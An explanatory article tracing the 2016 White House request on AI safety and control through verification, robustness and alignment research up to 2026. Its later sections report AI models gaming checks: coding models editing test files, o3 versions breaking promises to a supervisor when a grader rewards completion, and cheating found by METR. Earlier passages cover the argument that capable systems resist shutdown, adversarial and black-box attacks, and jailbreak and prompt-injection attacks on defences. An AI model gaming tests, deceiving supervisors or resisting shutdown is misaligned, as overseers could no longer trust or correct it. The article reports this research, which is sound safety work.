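# Safety and control of AI systems: the White House's 2016 question and what became of it

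## The 2016 request and the disagreement among those who answered

The safety and control of AI systems is a branch of research and engineering concerned with whether a system does what its designers intended, even in conditions they did not foresee, and whether people can correct or stop it when it goes wrong. In the summer of 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president on science, asked the public about the subject. AI laboratories, academic societies, lobby groups and private citizens responded, a few months after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Most of those who wrote about safety agreed that it needed research, but they disagreed, sometimes sharply, about whether the long-term danger was real enough to plan for.

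### The request and the workshop

A request for information is a formal government call for public comment, and it does not oblige anyone to act on the answers. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) appeared in the Federal Register on 27 June. OSTP wanted a view of AI across all sectors so that it could recommend directions for research, and it listed eleven topics. Four were broad: law and governance, AI for public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. Six dealt with the needs of the field, such as research gaps, training, data sets and prizes, and the last invited anything else. The third topic read only "the safety and control issues for AI", and OSTP defined neither safety nor control. Respondents could skip any topic. They had until 22 July, less than four weeks, and OSTP would not consider replies of more than 2,000 words. These limits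 may explain why so many of the arguments came without much evidence.

Felten and Lyons (2016), the OSTP officials who announced the release of the replies, counted 161 of them. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, gave the release date as 6 September. Some parties are counted more than once. In the file that OSTP released, X, the experimental arm of Google's parent company, appears twice with almost the same text, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, filed two different replies under two names. The file is good evidence of which arguments people were making in 2016, but it is poor evidence of how many people believed them, because the respondents chose to write in and were not sampled.

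The day after the notice appeared, OSTP and Carnegie Mellon University held a public workshop on safety and control, the third of four that OSTP had planned for the year. In *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, Spice (2016) announced 17 technical experts from universities, companies such as Google, Microsoft and Uber, and government bodies including DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. William Scherlis, who directed the university's Institute for Software Research, organised the workshop. He saw an opportunity to make safety part of AI engineering practice while that practice was still forming, preferably without limiting too much what the systems could do or learn.

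The organisers' reasoning was partly commercial. On the event's web page, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016), they reported that many technical leaders now saw confidence in safety as the main limit on the use of AI. Some experts ranked the ability to assure safety above better algorithms. The organisers' standard example was a self-driving car that has to get its driver's attention and hand over control in a highway construction zone on a rainy night. The case gets harder if the car's software keeps learning, because its behaviour then changes, and harder again if it meets other systems that are also learning. A separate technical meeting the day before was to bring AI researchers together with specialists in assurance, which means showing that a system is safe enough to use. None of the questions Spice set out concerned machines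 more capable than people.

### What "safety and control" covered

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit best known for its concern with machines far more capable than people, divided the research most clearly. Its categories were value specification, high reliability and error tolerance.

Value specification is work on giving a system the right goal. Many AI systems try to maximize a quantity called the objective function, so a designer has to find one that captures what the operators mean. MIRI's example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal model in which a machine infers a person's goals instead of receiving them as a finished formula. High reliability concerns whether a system dependably pursues the goal it is given, and whether anyone can verify that it does. MIRI's example was PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a theory of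 how many examples a learner needs before its error rate falls below a chosen bound ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Work on error tolerance aims to keep mistakes from doing much harm, on the assumption that designers will still make them. One approach would be an objective function that lets people shut a system down and gives the system no incentive to prevent or cause the shutdown.

Of the eight research directions that MIRI labelled by category, five fell under high reliability, two under error tolerance and only one under value specification, which is a little surprising given MIRI's reputation. Some of the high-reliability directions were close to ordinary software engineering, such as checking that a safety property still holds after a system has adapted. Others were more abstract, such as extending probability theory to cover uncertainty about mathematical facts.

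Several respondents relied on a different list, the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016). The problems concern accidents, which the paper defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The paper sorts the problems by the point at which the design goes wrong and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

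| Problem | Where the design goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers one task and ignores the rest of the surroundings | Knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | The true objective costs too much to check often | Must treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, and can seldom ask |
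| Safe exploration | The system learns by trying things, and some trials do lasting damage | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from conditions in training | Brings habits from the office to a factory floor |

A designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but a room contains too many similar things to list. One remedy is to penalise change in general, by subtracting a term that grows with d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the room's present state and its starting state. As Amodei and colleagues pointed out, a robot with that penalty would also resist changes made by other people, since those increase the distance just as much. The designer can avoid this by comparing the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but this creates another problem, because suddenly doing nothing may be harmful when the robot is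 carrying a heavy box. MIRI listed much the same problem, which it called low-impact agents, under error tolerance rather than wrong goals, so the two schemes do not correspond exactly.

People with very different views of the future could endorse the paper's list, partly because it left out superintelligent agents. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing such agents tended to produce imprecise speculation, and that researchers could study accidents in existing machine learning. Alex Kozak of X repeated all five problems to OSTP and called them the right technical challenges. Google's Andrew Kim, in an extract reprinted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, cited the paper as the kind of rigorous engineering research that solutions should be based on. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, also recommended it. Two of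 the institute's own four priorities, scalable oversight and reward hacking, have the same names as problems in the paper. William Rinehart of the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, repeated the paper's classification of accidents almost unchanged, without naming the paper, in a reply to OSTP that argued for leaving AI developers largely alone.

### How serious was the long-term risk?

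Those who wanted research before capable systems arrived included MIRI, whose researchers feared that a machine would pursue its programmed goal too well when that goal was not quite the intended one. They did not expect machines to become conscious and rebel, as in films. To explain the danger, MIRI quoted Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading undergraduate textbook on AI. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, changes in the other n − k variables don't affect how well the system meets its objective. It will therefore often push them to extremes for a slight gain in the k that count. If people care about one of the neglected variables, the result can be very bad even though the system has done exactly what its objective required. Russell added that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in operation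 and to acquire resources, simply because both help with its task.

MIRI compared the difficulty to writing a tax code. Designers of incentives often get results they did not want, even though the people responding to the incentives have some goodwill and common sense. An advanced machine might have neither, and would act far faster. Nobody knew when such machines would arrive, but MIRI thought it prudent to begin the research that could be done at once.

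The Future of Life Institute reached the same conclusion by considering human limitations. In its first filing, Richard Mallah expected AI systems to outgrow human understanding quickly, while pressure for efficiency led people to depend on them more and cede control to them. Anthony Aguirre, in a passage of the second filing that MIRI reprinted, focused more on tacit knowledge. He argued that people leave much of what they value out of any formal statement because they take it for granted, and that even with great effort they cannot reliably identify what they have left out. If he was right, a longer list of rules would not solve the problem.

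Bostrom, replying for the Future of Humanity Institute, cited a survey of AI experts that he had conducted with Vincent Müller, in which most expected AI to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person before 2050. He granted that the systems of 2016 were nowhere near powerful enough to threaten society, and thought regulation on such grounds extremely premature. He wanted research instead. OpenAI's reply, submitted by Ian Goodfellow, took the same side more briefly. He gave three sentences to systems that learn what their users want, a matter for "the very long term", and far more space to attacks that were already possible, such as altering a photograph imperceptibly so that a machine misreads it. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, argued that the field will move by default towards general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive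 tasks, because every step in that direction has commercial value of its own. The worry extended beyond academics and non-profits. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote of general AI's "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of more than 3,000 members, took a position in between. Stephen Smith, writing on its behalf, told OSTP that research on safer methods was urgent and that the field needed a discipline of AI safety engineering. He was concerned that autonomous systems can make decisions faster and more widely than people can monitor them, as had already happened in high-speed trading, and he suggested that government consider limits in some settings. But he regarded loss of control of an AI system as no different from loss of control of any other autonomous system. He added that most AI researchers were sceptical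 of superintelligence as Bostrom had described it.

The respondents disagreed about engineering as well as dates. If losing control of an AI system is an ordinary malfunction, the methods of older engineering fields should mostly apply. Andrew Critch of MIRI, who filed his own reply, gave a reason to doubt that they would. A system that searches hard for ways to achieve its objective may also find ways around its designers' constraints. Designers therefore need the habits of computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. In machine learning, building something and seeing what happens is often faster, but Critch thought this was a poor way to approach a machine more capable than its makers.

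Both camps also said that experts agreed with them. MIRI wrote that AI experts largely agreed that machines would eventually surpass people in general reasoning. Smith wrote that most were sceptical. Sven Koenig, for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, wrote that most experts thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come. These claims conflict less than they seem. A researcher could expect machines to match people at most jobs by 2050, doubt that they would go far beyond that, and not be alarmed by a date 34 years away. Bostrom and Price did cite a survey, the same one, but the results they quoted were about what machines would be able to do, not whether that would be dangerous.

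Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, told OSTP that people who feared rogue AI misunderstood the technology because they assumed machines could become sentient. AI, he wrote, "operates within the parameters that humans permit". This is a fair reply to Hollywood, but it doesn't address MIRI's argument, which didn't depend on sentience and concerned what happens when people set the parameters badly. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan sent OSTP a story that illustrates the problem without a superhuman machine. In 2032 a social media company runs a system whose only goal is profit. The system finds that profits are 0.6% higher when Party A holds the presidency, and that it can nudge supporters of Party B by showing them 30% more posts from friends who favour Party A. It does so in five swing states, though nobody has told it whether it may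 interfere in an election. Toyama thought that social media companies could already do each part of this in 2016, but that a person would still have to put the parts together.

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, had a stronger objection. In his answer on social and economic effects, he wrote that nobody had quantified the risk of a runaway AI, or even shown that one was possible. He argued that officials who talked about it as a known danger would invite rules that slowed useful technology, so they should wait until the prospect of harm became realistic. This is coherent advice about regulation, and Bostrom's own advice was similar. It would be self-defeating if applied to research, since a risk that nobody studies will stay unquantified. Hagemann does not seem to have meant it that way, because he quoted with approval the Future of Life Institute's call to support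 safety research. Day also wanted government to fund basic research into safety.

Other critics worried more about the harm done by the fear itself. Koenig argued that exaggerated belief in AI leads people to use it carelessly where it does not work, and that the disappointment then turns into a backlash against research. Graham Gilmer of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton complained that talk of killer robots drew attention away from harms already under way. His example was software for predicting reoffending, which was twice as likely to wrongly mark black defendants as high risk. Daniel Castro and Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, called the idea that AI might wipe out humanity a myth. Of these objections, Gilmer's had the most evidence, but it concerns how to divide attention between present and future harms, not whether the future ones are real.

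DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory behind AlphaGo, did not discuss long-term alignment. Sean Legassick's reply for the company covered data security, bias, ethics courses, outside reviewers for its health projects and a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, and it described AI as a tool that people "will design, control and direct". The omission is weak evidence of what DeepMind's researchers believed. Bostrom told OSTP that two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, shared his concerns, and his institute had just collaborated with the company on a paper on keeping a learning system from resisting interruption.

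## Verification and robustness: making a system do what was specified

A system can have the right goal and still fail to carry it out. Several replies to OSTP concentrated on this more modest problem, which MIRI had classed under high reliability. Verification means proving or checking that a system meets a stated specification. Robustness means that the system keeps working correctly when its inputs are unusual, hostile or unlike the data it learned from.

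### Adversarial examples

The attacks that worried Goodfellow at OpenAI rely on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause errors in a learned system. Goodfellow and two colleagues had proposed an explanation in 2014 that involves nothing more complicated than a weighted sum.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results to get a score s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and reports a stop sign when s is positive. An attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. The attacker raises the score most by adding 0.01 to inputs with positive weights and subtracting 0.01 from inputs with negative weights. Every change then raises the score, for a total increase of 0.01 × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). With 1,000 inputs and an average weight size of 0.1, the increase is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1, enough to make the classifier report a stop sign for an image that scored −0.8. Random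 noise of the same size changes the score much less because most of its effects cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1, noise typically moves the score by about 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or 0.03. A system can therefore pass many tests on images with random noise and still fail against an attacker who knows its weights.

Many real networks behave almost like a weighted sum for small changes in their inputs. The attacker calculates how much the score would change for a tiny change in each input, and uses the signs of those numbers in place of the signs of the weights.

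The attacker often doesn't need the target's weights either. Models trained for the same task on similar data tend to learn similar things, so an input that fools one often fools another. In the example above, suppose a second model's weights are the same size as the first's and have the same sign on three quarters of the inputs. The same alteration still moves its score by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) tried this on a handwritten-digit classifier that the company MetaMind hosted. They could only query the classifier, so they sent it images, trained a substitute on its answers, and built adversarial examples against the substitute. MetaMind's classifier misread 84% of them. Goodfellow was one of the researchers, which may explain why his reply to OSTP treated such attacks as a present problem.

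### Why program verification did not carry over

One response to an attacker is to prove that no attack exists. MIRI told OSTP that many of the techniques used for high-assurance software "cannot be applied to modern ML algorithms", and it wanted verification and machine learning specialists to work together. Strategy 4 of the government's October research plan also called for verification research. MIRI did not explain why the techniques could not be applied, but the reasons are not hard to infer.

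A sorting program can be specified in one line: the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. The parts of its code also have known jobs, so a verifier can prove something about each part and combine the results. A neural network that detects pedestrians has neither advantage. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, which is why engineers turned to learning. The network's code is a few lines of repeated arithmetic, and its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of learned numbers, none of which has a stated purpose.

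Researchers replaced the missing specification with a narrower one. They take a photograph that the network labels correctly and ask whether the label stays the same for every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. This property is precise, but it covers so many images that testing cannot in practice establish it, only refute it by finding an image whose label changes. Even a proof of the property would fall far short of showing that the network recognises pedestrians.

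The simplest method of proof, interval bounds, carries a range of possible values through the network. Take a very small network,

f(x) = relu(2x − 1) − relu(x), for x between 0.4 and 0.6,

where relu(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The quantity 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so relu(2x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.2. The other term, relu(x), lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The largest possible difference is 0.2 − 0.4, and the method has proved that f is at most −0.2.

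The true maximum is −0.4. The function equals −x below x = 0.5 and x − 1 above it, reaching −0.4 at both ends of the range. If the specification requires f to be at most −0.3, the network meets it, but interval bounds cannot show this. The bound is loose because it combines the highest value of relu(2x − 1), at x = 0.6, with the lowest value of relu(x), at x = 0.4, although no single x produces both.

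This error compounds in a larger network, because every layer receives ranges that already include impossible combinations and produces wider ranges from them. If each layer adds up 100 inputs with weights of average size 0.1, the width of the range can grow tenfold per layer and 100,000-fold after five layers. The true output may hardly move, because most of the changes cancel, so the bound is still correct but too wide to be useful.

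There are two main remedies, and the best current tools use both. One tracks how each quantity depends on x. Over this range relu(2x − 1) never exceeds the straight line x − 0.4, so f is at most (x − 0.4) − x = −0.4, which is its exact maximum. The other splits the problem into cases. Interval bounds on the halves from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.6 give −0.4 and −0.3, which is just enough to prove the claim. Splitting always works in principle for networks of this kind, but each relu whose input has an uncertain sign can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could give about 10⁹⁰.

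### What the tools can prove in 2026

Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition with shared hardware and time limits. The 2025 round had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

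That 94% is an average over very unequal problems. These are some of the winner's results:

| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small photographs (vision transformers) | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
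| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

Verification of the aircraft networks has made real progress. When researchers first studied these properties, some took days to check and some checks never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each. The result for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of the 18 claims allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but their architecture, which modern language models also use, contains operations that are harder to bound, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign claims.

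Verification tools have bugs too. ACT, another entrant, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. The designers had filtered out cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time would probably not be penalized on that benchmark. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

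The central measure for image classifiers is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a tool has proved that no small alteration changes the label. For one benchmark in the 2026 round, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks by a method meant to make such proofs possible, and ran the verification tool α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one network labelled 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A similar network labelled 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 35.5% for changes of up to 8 steps. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of unaltered images correctly, so provable robustness still involves a large loss of accuracy.

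A wider version of the first network shows how size makes verification harder. It was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%. The tool ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, against 6.6% for the smaller network. The wider network's true robustness could therefore be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the smaller one's from 66.0% to 72.6%, so these results don't show which is more robust.

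The competition's sentence benchmark concerns chatbots that must recognise when a user asks whether they are human, and medical chatbots that must recognise risky questions. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network of about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and asked whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. In 662 of 1,080 cases it misclassifies at least one point, despite having been trained against such errors. This count somewhat overstates the danger, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence a person could write. However, the proofs for the other 418 cases cover only the small network, not the language model that produces its input.

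Nothing comparable exists for a large language model as a whole. Some have a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16, and it is hard to say what the specification would be. The evidence on their robustness comes from attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or obey instructions planted in a document. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences' designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, and most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

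### Looking inside the network

If proof fails because a network's parts have no known purpose, researchers might try to find out what the parts do, which is the aim of interpretability research. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute told OSTP that robustness includes interpretability, and MIRI asked for formal tools to analyse how and why learning algorithms perform as they do. Castro and New, who opposed forcing companies to disclose their algorithms, pointed to a Carnegie Mellon method for determining why a system makes particular decisions without revealing its code.

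An explanation of one decision can expose a fault, for instance that a medical classifier relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the scan. But it does not show that the network will decide the next case for the same reason. To certify anything about the network, researchers need an account of it that holds for all the inputs in question, and a limit on how wrong that account could be.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed that this can be done on a very small scale. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest number from a short list, worked out how the networks did it, and used that understanding to prove a minimum accuracy. A proof can always check every possible input, but this soon takes too long. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful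 account of it gave a better guarantee. The main obstacle was that a proof has to assume the worst about each piece the account leaves unexplained, and these assumptions add up from one step to the next, as the interval bounds do.

For large models, interpretability is currently a way to find faults and test hypotheses about them. Failing to find a dangerous mechanism gives some reassurance but does not prove that none exists. The reassurance is stronger when researchers have explained more of the network.

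### Boeing's alternative

Boeing's Manuel Beltran told OSTP that testers could find out to some degree what a system that learns can do, but that "it will never be possible to prove that it cannot do something wrong". He recommended testing such a system in large numbers of randomly varied situations to estimate how often it fails, and then licensing it as a state licenses a human driver, instead of certifying it like an aircraft part. For transport, he wanted the test to include recorded emergencies, especially those from which a pilot had recovered.

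Beltran also wanted protection that did not depend on the learning system. In 2010 operators lost control of an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned naval helicopter, near Washington, and the control measures required by the relevant standard did not stop it. Boeing was investigating a separate, tamper-resistant device that would monitor the flight controls and carry out a fail-safe procedure whenever the aircraft departed from expected behaviour, even with no radio link. For the longer term, Beltran imagined a "kernel" inside the AI that the learning part could not override and that was simple and fixed enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

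Rare failures are a well-known difficulty for the statistical half of the plan. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is about e^(−pn). A tester therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. Deaths on American roads occur roughly once every 100 million miles, so showing that driving software matches that rate would take about 300 million miles without a death. The software would have to stay the same during the test, and the test roads would have to be like those it will meet later.

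The external fail-safe avoids this problem if the device can recognise trouble and a safe response exists. A helicopter can hover or land, but the safe response for a car in the fast lane of a freeway is less obvious. David Heiner's reply for Microsoft raised a related point, drawing on a talk by Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz at the technical meeting before the Carnegie Mellon workshop. Since engineers cannot model every failure in advance, Horvitz wanted systems to handle "unknown unknowns" by watching for anomalies, comparing several models of the same problem, asking people for help, or choosing a cautious action even if it performs somewhat worse.

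Boeing's approach and formal proof are less opposed than Beltran suggested, because verification tools can handle a small, fixed supervisor. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that certify the safety of simple control systems. Tools try to prove or refute that the system satisfies its safety constraints and, once inside the safe region, never leaves it. This must hold for every state within set bounds, not just those near a few examples. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. However, these systems have only two to six state variables, and the proofs assume that the model of the system's physics is right.

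### Distributional shift

All of these methods assume something about the conditions in which a system will be used. Distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use, undermines statistical guarantees. The PAC bounds that MIRI cited, for instance, assume that future examples come from the same source as the training examples. Suppose a driving system makes a mistake in 0.1% of ordinary situations and 20% of those involving roadworks. If roadworks make up 0.1% of the test situations, the measured error rate is 0.12%. On a new route where they make up 5%, the same software has an error rate of 1.1%, about nine times as high.

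Verification can cover a shift that somebody has described mathematically in advance. In the 2026 competition, six tools settled all 72 cases in which a second network slanted images of handwritten digits. Another benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 cases, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Mallah thought a system should at least detect that its data no longer resemble what it learned from, which is useful if there is something safe to do next.

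Construction zones, the example Carnegie Mellon University chose for the 2016 workshop, were a real problem for driverless cars in 2026. On 11 November 2026 California barred driverless cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, from the state's freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo says there were no resulting collisions or injuries.

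Fortune also reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis is the company's own, but the mileage is large and injury crashes are common enough to count. The result is consistent with the freeway ban, because the average mostly reflects ordinary driving and a fault that appears only at closed freeway lanes could have almost no effect on it. It is also uncertain whether distributional shift caused the fault, since Waymo's cars must have met many roadworks before, and the error could have been in how the software planned its route.

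California in effect dealt with Waymo as Beltran had suggested, by letting the cars drive without a proof of safety and restricting them when they caused problems. The cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets in mid-November.

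## Value alignment and human control: specifying the right goal and being able to stop

Proving that a system meets its specification does not make it safe if the specification is wrong. Value alignment means making a system's goals match what its users or society want. Stuart Russell warned, in words MIRI quoted to OSTP, that an optimiser will often push variables its objective omits to extreme values.

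Suppose a system divides 10 units of a resource between two goods, a and b. People value both, and the true value of a split is √(ab), but the designer included only a in the reward.

| a | b | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The reward is highest at a = 10, where the true value is 0, while the best split gives 5. A weak system that starts at a = 2 and gets only as far as a = 5 makes people better off, so the reward would look sound in early tests. Stronger optimisation does the harm, much of it at the very end. Moving the last tenth of a unit from b to a lowers the true value by about as much as moving the three units between a = 5 and a = 8.

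The example depends on a and b competing for the same resource. If b used none of it, the system would have no reason to reduce b, which is presumably why Russell wrote that this happens "often" and not always. Adding b to the reward would fix the problem, but only if the designer knows b is missing. The system could instead stop once its plan is good enough, an idea that Jessica Taylor of MIRI discussed in a 2016 talk as mild optimisation. Stopping at a = 7 would leave a true value of about 4.6, but the designer has to choose the stopping point without knowing about b.

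Bostrom's reply for the Future of Humanity Institute, which MIRI reprinted in part, listed four "shovel ready" research topics on which work could begin at once: value learning, reward hacking, scalable oversight and interruptibility.

### Value learning

If people can't write down what they want, a machine might work it out from what they do. An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the reward that a person's behaviour would maximise. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in using it for alignment. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee could end up trying to get coffee for itself rather than for the person. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare beans are or what to do when something goes wrong.

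Their alternative is a two-player game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. The human knows the parameter θ, which determines what the human values. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the human, so it keeps the same aim while revising its estimate of what that aim requires.

In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips, each worth θ to the human, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the human strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 to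 teach the robot and gains 4.1 from what it then makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, where demonstrations designed to inform the robot beat expert ones on every measure.

The model requires the human to know θ, at least well enough to act on it. Its best solutions also require the two players to agree on a strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called infeasible in reality. Finally, the robot needs a reasonable theory of human error. In their simulations, it learned less when it expected the human to act perfectly or randomly than when it expected something in between.

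Companies adopted a cruder method that is much easier to use. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which they preferred. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r so that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B was 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A clip that scores two points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. The robot then practised to raise its score, and it learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI later had people compare written answers in the same way. In 2022 its raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with this training to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training on human feedback soon became standard for chatbots.

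This solved part of the problem, since nobody could have written a formula for a helpful answer. But the reward model captures what people approve of when they compare two answers and omits whatever they don't notice, so Russell's argument applies to its score. Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2022, using a larger reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. As they optimised a language model against the learned score, that score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then fell, much as in the table above.

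Disagreement between people is a separate problem. If 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the formula scores A only 0.4 points higher, but a system that maximises the score will choose A every time. Developers also usually finish fitting the reward model before they optimise against it, so the system treats the score as the goal, without the robot's continuing uncertainty about θ.

### Reward hacking

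Bostrom's institute wanted designs that would not reach destructive solutions by taking their objective very literally, for example by causing problems to earn rewards for solving them. A textbook case is a vacuum robot that is rewarded for each piece of dirt it picks up, so it dumps the dirt out and picks it up again.

By 2026, the problem of specifying the right goal usually came up in computer programming. Developers give a language model a coding task, run automatic tests on its solution and reward it if the tests pass. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained two models this way without checking how they reached their solutions, and both learned to edit the test files.

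A model like this may have learned a few tricks, or it may have learned more generally to work out what the grader rewards and do that. It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers' intentions act identically whenever the two agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these models apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are swapped. No document shows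 a model acting on either preference.

The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which the copies broke it:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
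| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on which behavior the grader preferred. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result. The grader's preference also gained influence over the run when the choice had no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Results changed comparatively little when users, company leadership and a fictional EU law were set against each other. This difference makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

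Training that rewards hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. Swapping the preferences moved one coding habit towards the grader's choice by an average of 86 percentage points in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and by 33 points in the original. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the figure rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results come from one training run, and these versions of o3 differ from the one OpenAI released. The measurement is also imperfect. When Højmark and colleagues trained three models to favour a known party, the method identified the ones that favoured the grader and the leadership, but the one meant to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers thought this model had learned its preference poorly. Released models have cheated too. The researchers cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6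 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than it had in any other public model on that test setup.

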